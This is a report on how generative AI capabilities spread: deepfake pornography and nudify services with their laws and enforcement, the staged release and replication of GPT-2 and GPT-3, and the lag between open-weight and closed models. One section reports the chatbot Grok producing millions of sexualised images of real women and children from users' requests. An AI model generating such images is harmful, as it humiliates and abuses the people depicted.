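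DeepNude appeared on 23 June 2019, and its users did not have to train a model. It turned a photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude in 30 seconds, and it worked only on women because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women. Ajder and colleagues report that a critical article on 27 June brought so many visitors that the website went down within a day, and the makers announced that they would release no further versions. People who already had the program repackaged it and passed it on. Two new services offered a supposedly improved version for $1 a photo or $20 a month. The makers put the original up for sale in July, and an anonymous buyer paid $30,000 for it.

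### From actresses to classmates

Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019, up from 7,964 in December 2018, and 96 percent were pornographic. On the five leading deepfake pornography sites, every subject was a woman and 99 percent worked in entertainment. The count covered only English-language sources and could not include videos that people kept private.

*Behind the Deepfake* (2024) cites a later count of 95,820 videos in 2023, six and a half times Deeptrace's count. The company Home Security Heroes produced that figure, and its method may have differed from Deeptrace's. Counts of published videos also became less useful around then, because people were increasingly making fake nudes on demand and sharing them in private chats.

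Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, dates this change to 2023. General-purpose image models could by then make a fake nude from a single photo, and girls in at least nine countries discovered that male classmates had made such images of them. "Nudify" services let people use these models through a simple website or app. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts more than 200 such services.

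Indicator reported that ten leading nudify sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), published by the same outlet, reported more than 38 million visits to the ten most visited sites a year later. Use has probably grown, but perhaps by less than the nearly fourfold difference between these figures, because the earlier article may have covered a different selection of sites.

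Surveys are a better guide than visits to how many people the images depict, though they miss victims who don't know what has happened. The child-safety organisation Thorn found that 6 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 said someone had targeted them with deepfake nudes, and UNICEF estimates up to 1.2 million child victims of sexual deepfakes in 11 countries. The Online Journalism Awards cite both figures.

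The largest known burst of such images came from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which has an account on the social network X. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and users flooded the account with requests to undress women and children in real photos. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, and estimates that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

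The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok had generated about three million sexualized images, including some 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images and used a broader definition that included men. It did not look at the original photos or prompts or establish who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, so some of the images may show people who asked for them. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53 percent of the images in a separate sample of similar size showed people in minimal clothing.

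At its peak in 2023, MrDeepfakes hosted 43,000 videos of about 3,800 people. An explicit video usually does more harm than an image of someone in a bikini, so this total is not directly comparable with Grok's. Nudify services had for years been able to do what Grok did. Output rose fourteenfold because Grok was free, built into a social network and advertised by its owner.

### Generators that their makers withheld

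A hobbyist brought face swapping to the public and had no interest in restricting it. Large companies developed several other generators but withheld them at first, partly because they feared misuse.

| Capability | Restricted first showing | Open release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from text | DALL-E 2 (OpenAI), 6 April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, 22 August 2022 | 4½ months |
| Voice cloning | Google's paper, June 2018 | Corentin Jemine's code, June 2019 | About 12 months |
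| Video from text | Sora (OpenAI), 15 February 2024 | HunyuanVideo (Tencent), 3 December 2024 | 9½ months |
| Video from text | Sora (OpenAI), 15 February 2024 | Wan 2.1 (Alibaba), 25 February 2025 | Just over 12 months |

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion were close in quality, though Stable Diffusion was worse at following complicated descriptions. OpenAI admitted users to DALL-E 2 from a waiting list and blocked sexual content and pictures of real people. Stable Diffusion was far more useful for abuse because anyone with a gaming PC could run it, switch off its filter and train it further on pictures of a particular person.

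Some of Stable Diffusion's developers had published its underlying method in December 2021, before OpenAI showed DALL-E 2. The two projects were therefore running in parallel, and the lag of four and a half months does not measure how long it took to copy DALL-E 2. OpenAI dropped DALL-E 2's waiting list on 28 September 2022, five weeks after Stable Diffusion's open release.

Variants for imitating particular people soon became popular. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined 4,358 variants of Flux, a later open-weight image model, on two model-sharing sites and classed 29 percent as deepfake models. Users of one site, Civitai, had downloaded deepfake variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux almost 1.5 million times. Civitai also let users offer rewards for custom work. Of 321 deepfake requests in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), 289 were for deepfakes of women.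 Only 24 asked for sexual or other adult material, but anyone who downloads a model of someone's face can use it for purposes the request didn't mention.

Voice cloning is the clearest case of replication. Google's researchers described in a paper how to imitate a speaker from a few seconds of audio, and published samples but not the model. A year later, Jemine, a master's student at the University of Liège, posted a working version built from the paper, though it sounded rougher than Google's samples. Since one student managed it, the delay probably had more to do with how few people tried than with how hard it was.

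Scammers may have used voice cloning before Jemine's code was available. *Deepfakes Go Mainstream* describes a 2019 fraud in which scammers took hundreds of thousands of dollars from a British energy company by imitating its chief executive's voice. The fraud took place in March, three months before Jemine's release, but Ajder and colleagues describe such uses of synthetic audio only as alleged. By September 2019 they had found sellers offering custom voice clones at $10 per 50 words.

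The video models are the least comparable pair. OpenAI's first Sora clips ran for up to a minute, and the company chose which ones to show. HunyuanVideo and Wan produced clips of about five seconds that looked nearly as good over that length, but neither model could sustain a scene for a minute. An open equivalent of what OpenAI first showed therefore took more than a year to appear. HunyuanVideo became available six days before OpenAI began selling access to Sora on 9 December 2024.

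Nudify services need only a few seconds of video. Around May 2025, some three months after Wan's release, Indicator found that more and more of them could turn one photo into a short explicit video. It is unclear which models they used, but Ding and colleagues report that people are adapting open-weight video models for sexual deepfakes, as they did the image models. In December 2026 Mantzarlis found that at least two of the biggest nudify sites sent users' photos to a model labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

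### Sexual abuse came first and election fakes later

The first public face swaps were sexual images of women who had not agreed to them, so sexual abuse began without any lag. Private individuals became targets within three months. Politicians and journalists nevertheless paid at least as much attention to elections. In October 2019, California outlawed deepfakes of candidates in the 60 days before a vote (Tech Brew, 2019). That month, VICE pointed out that people were still using deepfakes mainly to harass women.

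By then, suspicion of deepfakes had already had some effect on politics. In late 2018 Gabon's government released a video of President Ali Bongo, who had been out of sight for months after a stroke. Bongo looked strange, and opponents called the video a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video as evidence that something was wrong. Ajder and colleagues report that forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation. A widely known capability can therefore do damage even when nobody has used it, because it gives people a new reason to doubt genuine recordings.

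Prominent fakes aimed at voters came about six years after the Reddit forum and more than four years after the open voice-cloning code. In September 2023, two days before Slovakia's election, a fake recording circulated in which the opposition leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording changed the result. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a cloned voice of Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the primary, which Biden won easily.

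Kapoor and Narayanan studied 78 uses of AI in elections in 2024. They found that half involved no attempt to deceive, and judged that people could have made the deceptive content cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election misinformation its fact-checkers rated that year. Meta has an interest in a low figure, and fact-checkers miss what people share in private messages. Still, if deepfakes had swung a major election in 2024, there would probably be better evidence by now.

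A fake nude humiliates its subject even when everyone knows it is fake. A political fake has to persuade many people while opponents and reporters debunk it, and a real video with a misleading caption is often just as effective. Fraud can succeed by deceiving just one person. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues.

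### Laws and closures

Virginia and California gave victims of sexual deepfakes legal protection in 2019, but the United States had no federal law against publishing such images until President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, seven and a half years after the Reddit forum opened. The act's criminal ban on publishing real or AI-made intimate images without consent took effect immediately, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026). Each violation can cost a platform $53,088.

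In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for an early effect of the bill. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025, and a week later MrDeepfakes closed, saying that a crucial service provider had dropped it. The researchers examined three other forums where people share or request sexual fakes. To estimate what would have happened in each relevant section without these events, they combined other pornographic sections of the same forum so that the combination matched the section's trend before the vote.

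One forum's deepfake section received 737 more posts a week than this estimate. On another forum, the section for AI-generated material received 103 more a week, while the number of posts labelled "fakes" or "celebrities" did not change significantly. 4chan's board for adult requests received 3,294 more a week. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board and found that 86 percent were requests for sexual fakes, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

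It is less certain that the law and the closure caused these increases. The rise on the first forum began in mid-March, before either event, and 4chan was offline for 11 days in April. 4chan also had so few comparable boards that even the most extreme possible result would occur by chance one time in ten.

The study did not measure how much activity disappeared with MrDeepfakes, so it does not directly show whether total activity fell. But MrDeepfakes had received only 48,734 posts in several years, an average of well under 200 a week. Unless it was much busier at the end, the other forums gained more activity than was lost when it closed. At the time of the study, nobody was yet enforcing the law against platforms, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that the three forums were taking anything down.

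Enforcement increased in 2026. The Justice Department seized deepfake sites in June (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). In September the Manhattan district attorney seized 12 more, which hosted videos of over 1,200 people (Greig, *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*, 2026). Twelve is a substantial number compared with the 88 sites that researchers found hosting sexual deepfakes in February and March, 38 of which were devoted to them (Novaknown, *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running*, 2026). Nobody has yet published a study of whether the seizures reduced viewing or just moved it to other sites.

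Laws against the tools themselves must also define what to ban, which is difficult. Masnick and Moody of the blog Techdirt write that Minnesota's anti-nudify law covers images of the inner thigh and applies even if the person depicted did not object. They expect that parts of the law violate the right to free speech. A judge ruled against Musk's challenge in September 2026, citing a delay of almost three months in suing.

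### Does friction reduce use?

Nudify services depend on other companies for hosting, logins and advertising. Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of the 85 sites that Lakatos and Mantzarlis examined in 2025, and users could log in to 53 of them with a Google account. Indicator reported that Meta ran more than 25,000 advertisements for nudify services that year, despite promising a crackdown in June.

App stores acted late and have had trouble enforcing their rules. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). By mid-October Apple had banned apps that make intimate images without consent, along with features hidden from its reviewers (CaraComp, 2026, *Deepfake Protection*). Two weeks later WIRED revealed a network of more than 400 apps and web domains that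 posed as pet-portrait makers, fitness programs or language courses. Their operators could use an outside server to turn them into a sexual deepfake tool. Apple removed 19 (Radar Digital, *More than 400 AI apps and sites were hiding abusive deepfakes*).

The stores also earn money from these apps, though it is hard to tell how much. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) cites an estimate of $3.9 billion in combined revenue. Sherman works for a campaign group and counts Grok among the apps, but most people who pay for a general chatbot don't do so to make fake nude images.

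The best evidence that friction works comes from Grok. On 8 January 2026, X limited image-making by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly, according to Conger and colleagues. A week later, X said it would block requests for real people in revealing clothing, and the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's own app and website continued to make sexual images in private, so some users may have moved there. X could also act overnight because it controlled the account, whereas nobody can add a paywall to the copies of Stable Diffusion on people's own machines.

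Australia has put pressure on nudify services one by one. In late 2025 the regulator, eSafety, announced that a company had withdrawn three of them after an official warning. The three had been receiving about 100,000 Australian visits a month, and later relaunched under a new owner with age checks. By June 2026 the country's seven most popular services had all withdrawn or taken steps to comply, according to eSafety's *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia*. These measures probably put off many schoolchildren, who are unlikely to look hard for a replacement. But eSafety has not published figures on how many users switched to smaller services, and age checks don't stop adults from making fake nude images of colleagues.

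The European Union went further and banned AI systems for making non-consensual intimate deepfakes. Lawmakers agreed on the ban in March 2026, largely because of Grok, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. Since 2 December, nobody may sell or use an AI system to make such images (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*). The ban took effect 11 months after the Grok episode and nine years after the Reddit forum.

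On the morning the ban began, Mantzarlis could still reach nine of the ten most visited nudify sites from Germany and Italy. Most relied on users to tick a box confirming consent. When Mantzarlis and a colleague uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites, none rejected it for its content, eight began undressing it without payment and six showed a nude for free. Because the person was not real, the test could not prove that the sites would do the same to a real woman without her consent. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process photos, or legally protecting tests that use real pictures people have donated for the purpose.

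## GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI restricted access to two text generators, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, before it put people on a waiting list for DALL-E 2. By 2024 a programmer could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20, according to Willison (2024), and anyone can now download models far better than GPT-2 or GPT-3. The two models are still useful to study because researchers recorded unusually well who caught up with them, when and at what cost.

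### What OpenAI withheld

GPT-2 is a language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text, so it can continue a passage from an opening sentence. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced it on 14 February 2019. The full version had 1.5 billion weights and learned from eight million web pages. It could write a page or more of coherent prose, though this usually took a few tries, and it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

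OpenAI published a technical paper and the smallest of four versions of GPT-2. It withheld the larger versions, the training code and the data because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing emails. OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that some researchers could reproduce and release the results. It hoped to limit how many groups did so at first and to give others time to discuss the consequences.

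The plan to release the larger versions in stages came only in May, as MIT Technology Review reported.

| Released in 2019 | Weights | Share of the full model | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | – |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

The scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, one of four institutions that studied the larger versions for OpenAI. People found the full model's writing only slightly more credible than the half-size version's, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Synced (2019) dates the full release to 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

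### Student copies

By then students had already copied GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, describes doing so in about 200 hours, mostly in April and May. He had never used this kind of model before. Google lent him the chips through a research programme, and the rest cost €600 to €800. He had to guess some of the training settings because OpenAI had not published them, so the copy was not exact. If it counts as a replication, the lag from first demonstration was about four months.

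Leahy promised to release the model on 1 July unless somebody gave a convincing reason not to, then decided against it after talking to other researchers. In August, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet released a full-sized version. The chip company NVIDIA had trained a model of the same type with more than five times as many weights.

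Later that month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, published a full-sized copy of GPT-2 that anyone could download. Their paper with colleagues, *OpenGPT-2*, puts the cost at about $50,000 at cloud prices, though Google again provided the computing. The copy predicted text about as well as the original on most test datasets. Gokaslan and Cohen had adapted the code of Grover, a similar model whose makers had also held back their largest versions. Holding back a model does less to stop copying if the code for training a similar one is public.

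Gokaslan and colleagues argued that withholding GPT-2 achieved little because so many people could replicate it, and that researchers needed such models to learn to detect machine-written text. They were probably right that it was easy to replicate. But more than five groups had been able to release a copy and had not, and a single release made their caution irrelevant, because when several groups have the same capability, the one least worried about releasing it determines when it comes out.

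The lag from first demonstration to open release was about six months. OpenAI withheld its own model for more than two months after that, even though anyone could download a close equivalent. It kept to its schedule to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

OpenAI had not released GPT-2's training data, so the students who copied the model collected their own from pages linked on Reddit. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported that their dataset was the most downloaded of 20,000 open datasets on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with about 1.2 million downloads in February 2023 alone.

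### Little sign of misuse

OpenAI spent the nine months watching for misuse, partly by monitoring forums where people had organised disinformation and harassment before. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, report that some people on these forums discussed misusing GPT-2, for instance for spam and phishing, and a few announced plans. None seemed to have the skill to carry them out, and OpenAI found nobody writing code to do so. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement, so the warning about misuse may have given some people the idea. The discussion had declined by mid-May.

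They also acknowledged that forum monitoring would miss skilled criminals and governments, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 or similar models. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, another of OpenAI's partners, showed that misuse was possible by training versions that wrote propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists.

None of this is good evidence that the delay prevented harm. Anyone could download OpenGPT-2 from August, and OpenAI had still seen no strong evidence of misuse by November. GPT-2 was probably not very useful to the people OpenAI was worried about. Getting it to produce convincing messages reliably still took a lot of human supervision, and a spammer needs only one good template, which a person can write in ten minutes.

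### How others caught up with GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and took about a hundred times as much computing to train as GPT-2. This time OpenAI did not release the weights for any size of the model, and outsiders could use it only through OpenAI's own service.

Ben Cottier, then a fellow at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, spent about 500 hours studying how large language models spread. His report, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, finished in December 2022, covers nine models, including GPT-3. It defines diffusion as the spread of "artifacts" among different actors. Artifacts include trained models, code, datasets and insights into methods, so diffusion can begin well before anyone besides the original developer has a working model.

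Cottier concentrates on three mechanisms:

- **Replication:** someone trains a model of the same design from scratch and gets within 2 percent of the original's test scores.
- **Incremental research:** someone changes an existing method slightly and gets a comparable or better result.
- **Open publication:** the developers of a model, dataset or method make it publicly available.

Until May 2022, incremental research was the main route to a model like GPT-3. A slightly different model brings its developers more attention than an exact copy, and it may also perform better or work in another language. Cottier counted nine models built this way, and none of their developers made the weights widely available.

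The first model better than GPT-3 was Gopher, built by DeepMind, an AI lab owned by Google's parent company. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, but did not announce it for another year. Anyone relying on public announcements would therefore have thought DeepMind needed about a year and a half. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, in which case the lag from private discovery to replication was 14 months.

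Cottier estimates that it took 23 months for an open model as good as GPT-3 to appear. That model was OPT-175B, which Meta published in May 2022 as an explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3. But OPT-175B was neither fully open nor really as good. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Cottier estimated that only hundreds to thousands of them could get access. OPT-175B's average accuracy on 14 tests was about 2 percent lower than GPT-3's, which only just met Cottier's threshold for an equally good model, and people who used both often found it much worse. In January 2023 Cottier accepted that OPT-175B was very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall, as was BLOOM, a model of similar size that anyone could download from July 2022.

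Cottier was 90 percent confident that, as of mid-November 2022, no freely downloadable model was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. By that stricter standard, the lag was probably more than 29 months. It arguably ended in early 2023 with Meta's LLaMA.

### Money and skill

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
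| All computing, including trials | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

These are Cottier's estimates, with 90 percent confidence ranges in brackets. The final training run became about seven times cheaper in two years, mainly because Meta used newer chips that could be up to six times as efficient. Meta's run still cost over thirty times as much as OpenGPT-2. Two students could borrow $50,000 worth of computing from Google, but not millions of dollars' worth.

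Cottier, writing for Rethink Priorities, ranks getting enough computing power as the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3 and finding skilled people as the second. Data cost far less, and most of the necessary insights were public. Money and skill can partly replace each other. Cottier estimates that with about $2 million for computing, only the best three to seven labs could have done it, because that budget required getting nearly everything right the first time. With about $10 million, four people with two years' relevant experience between them could have succeeded, because they could have afforded some failures. He was 85 percent confident that no university, very small company or independent group had publicly built such a model alone.

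Some groups avoided the cost by using donated computing. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied chips to EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective that Leahy had co-founded, and French public research agencies paid for the computing behind BLOOM. Both projects also used free software that NVIDIA and Microsoft had published for training large models. EleutherAI's best model in 2022 had 20 billion weights and still fell well short of GPT-3.

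OpenAI had kept its model and code private, but its paper gave the training settings. Cottier estimates that having the settings saved anyone replicating GPT-3 about 8 percent of the total computing cost (range 1 to 20 percent). EleutherAI used OpenAI's settings because it could not afford to search for its own.

### The effect of knowing that it works

Publicity did more than any other factor to speed up the spread. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data to build a model like GPT-3. According to Cottier, they had not realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve with size. They could learn both things from GPT-3 without access to its weights.

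A hypothetical lab is considering a $10 million model that would be worth $30 million if it worked. The lab gives it a one-in-five chance of working, so the expected value is $6 million and the lab doesn't build it. Then a rival shows that such a model works, but reveals nothing else. The lab now puts its own chances at four in five, which raises the expected value to $24 million, and it goes ahead.

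Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 brought forward the work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. By that estimate, Gopher would have been ready in mid-2021 if OpenAI had said nothing about GPT-3. The evidence for this is thin. One of Gopher's lead researchers told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", but DeepMind had begun working on larger language models before GPT-3 was public. A former Google engineer thought GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising.

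OpenAI tried to avoid attention by writing a dull paper about GPT-3, and Google searches for the model stayed very low for about six weeks. They rose sharply in July 2020, when people with early access to OpenAI's service posted examples of the model writing working computer code. A closed service prevents others from copying the weights, but its users can still publicize what the model can do.

A lab that wants to slow its rivals therefore has to keep its results secret as well as its weights. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months earlier. Both seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thinks the delays slowed others significantly but does not estimate by how much. A lab that waits also risks that a competitor may publish first and get the credit. A senior OpenAI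 employee described the months before the GPT-3 paper as "white-knuckling it".

### Groups that did not try

The 23-month lag reflects willingness to build GPT-3 as well as ability. People close to EleutherAI have argued that some capable groups chose not to replicate it. Cottier found only two explicit attempts at replication, by Meta and EleutherAI. The former Google engineer said that Google clearly had the resources even before OpenAI built GPT-3, though it might not have been a priority.

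For EleutherAI, ability mattered more. Sid Black, who did most of the work on its largest model, estimated a 40 to 50 percent chance that the team had enough skill to match GPT-3, and said it ran short of chips. Cottier thought even that estimate was too high. For Google and DeepMind, the lag mostly reflects when they decided that such a model was worth building, and a lab can make that decision much faster than it can raise money or train engineers. A forecast based on GPT-3's slow spread would have overestimated how long the next model would take to spread, because by then every large lab was trying.

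### Which of Cottier's expectations held

Cottier was 70 percent confident that the top three developers, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would publish less about their language models. This held almost immediately, when OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size, training data or training compute. Cottier was also 65 percent confident that Google would openly release fewer of its best models. Google has kept its strongest Gemini models closed and released the weights of smaller models called Gemma.

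Cottier also expected other developers to react by releasing more, and gave a 70 percent chance that for the next five years at least one developer would match the best models within a year and want to share the results. The five years are not over, but this has held so far on most measures, first through Meta and later through Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Z.ai.

Cottier also expected the leading developers to stay more than two years ahead of groups with fewer resources. That may still be true of university laboratories, which cannot pay for the largest training runs. But two years was much too long for well-funded companies outside the original three, since the usual estimates now put open-weight models three months to a year behind.

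Cottier left leaks and theft out of the main analysis because there was no known case involving a model like GPT-3, but warned that the incentive to steal would grow. In March 2023, three months after the study was finished, somebody posted LLaMA's weights online. Meta had intended to share them only with approved researchers.

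## How far open-weight models have trailed closed ones since 2023

Cottier's estimate of 23 months for GPT-3 covers a single model. Since 2023, companies have released language models too often to study each one that way, so researchers now compare the best open-weight model with the best closed one at regular intervals. Much of the difference between their estimates comes from how they measure the lag. All these estimates count only released models.

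### One scale for many tests

When a benchmark, or standard test for AI models, is new, every model fails nearly all the questions. A year or two later the best models get nearly all of them right, so no single benchmark can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains how the research organisation combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

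Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))). A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope determines how fast scores rise from there. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should therefore score 59 percent on WeirdML and 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

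Scores from models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50 percent on the easier test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, say 130. Model B scores 80 percent on the same test, which puts its capability 13.9 points higher, at 143.9. If B scores 50 percent on the harder test, which A was never tested on, that test's difficulty is also 143.9. Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks at once, and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

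Epoch AI's index puts every model on one scale, so the lag can be measured by comparing release dates. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the 90 percent ranges for the two scores overlap (148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and 151 to 161 for Gemini 3 Pro), so the models could be equally capable. To allow for this uncertainty, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test scores. It counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.

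### Three estimates from Epoch AI

| Published | Average lag | What Epoch AI compared |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | About a year | Scores on separate benchmarks |
| October 2025 | About 3 months | The index, January 2023 to October 2025 |
| May 2026 | 4 months | The index, each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 |

The measured lag depends heavily on the method, so the fall from a year to three months does not necessarily show that open models were catching up quickly. Estimates for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, differed widely. Cottier, who had led the first study and moved to Epoch AI, told TIME that the best open model was about a year behind. The study found that Llama 3.1 405B had taken 16 months to match the original GPT-4. On the index, however, Epoch AI rated the same model level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, and no closed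 model rated higher until OpenAI released o1-mini seven weeks later.

Both findings can be right, because closed models had improved fairly little since GPT-4. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI had spent that time making GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter. Open models took well over a year to match GPT-4, but about a month to match Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was slightly more capable. The average lag therefore depends on how many of the capability levels it includes were matched slowly and how many quickly.

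The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag grew. The October figure was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.3. It was also an average over capability levels, whereas the May figure was an average over days.

Four months is probably a low estimate of the lag in early 2026. If an open model had to score strictly higher than a closed one to count as caught up, the May estimate would be six months. The average gap on the index was eight points, and Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gain of eight points would take almost seven months.

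### The lag between releases

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, measured the lag with a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he counted the time from the first day a released closed model had scored as high to the day the open model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights public | Days behind at release |
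|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

DeepSeek-R1, released 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview, was the first open-weight model to come close to o1, which worked through problems at length before answering. Investors had assumed that Chinese companies were much further behind, and the release caused a sharp fall in technology shares.

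Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model already available in December, scored 337 to Ergo's 323, so Ergo's 175-day lag does not mean that open models fell behind that month. Ergo was the best American open-weight model, but on this measure it was about three months behind the best Chinese one.

Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same level. Nobody had published a better open-weight model by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days, and it will keep growing by a day each day until somebody does. If a new open-weight leader appeared every 90 days and was always 64 days behind on arrival, the lag would rise from 64 days to 154 between releases and average 109. Lags measured on release day are therefore shorter than Epoch AI's daily average would be for the same models.

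The measured gap also depends on the index used. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Moonshot's July model, Kimi K3, rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks. It scored higher than Claude Fable 5, a closed model from June, on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but on Raschka's index it only matched the level closed models had reached around April.

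### Is the lag shrinking?

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the lag on an older Artificial Analysis index peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, with DeepSeek-V3, and fell to about two to three and a half months by June 2026. The gap did narrow on this index, but measuring from the peak makes the improvement look larger. DeepSeek-R1 came out less than a month after DeepSeek-V3, and Raschka puts it only 130 days behind.

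In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), published around the same time, the AI company Doubleword drew a straight line through a similar set of lags. The line reached zero on the same day that Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. The article was partly a joke, and Doubleword warned that one benchmark does not give the whole picture.

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the lag moves in cycles, in which a closed lab finds a new way to make models useful and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did. They divide the history into three eras and conclude that open models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. Open models took 8.5 months to catch up with o1-preview, the first reasoning model. Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to catch up with Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the first reliable agent.

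The cycles are plausible, but three eras are too few to establish a halving. The result also depends on which closed model each era is measured from. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the analysis's own tests, and open models took six months to pass it. If the third era started with GPT-5.2, the lag would fall from 8.5 months to six.

### What the scores miss

The best closed models may finish training long before their release. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. If Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume, it waited 114 days before releasing Claude Fable 5. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5's level when Moonshot published it on 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5's release and 262 days after the assumed end of training. Moonshot also had its model for some time before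 publishing it, so the lag between the two labs was shorter than 262 days. But 262 days is the better figure for how long it took from when the capability first existed until anyone could download it.

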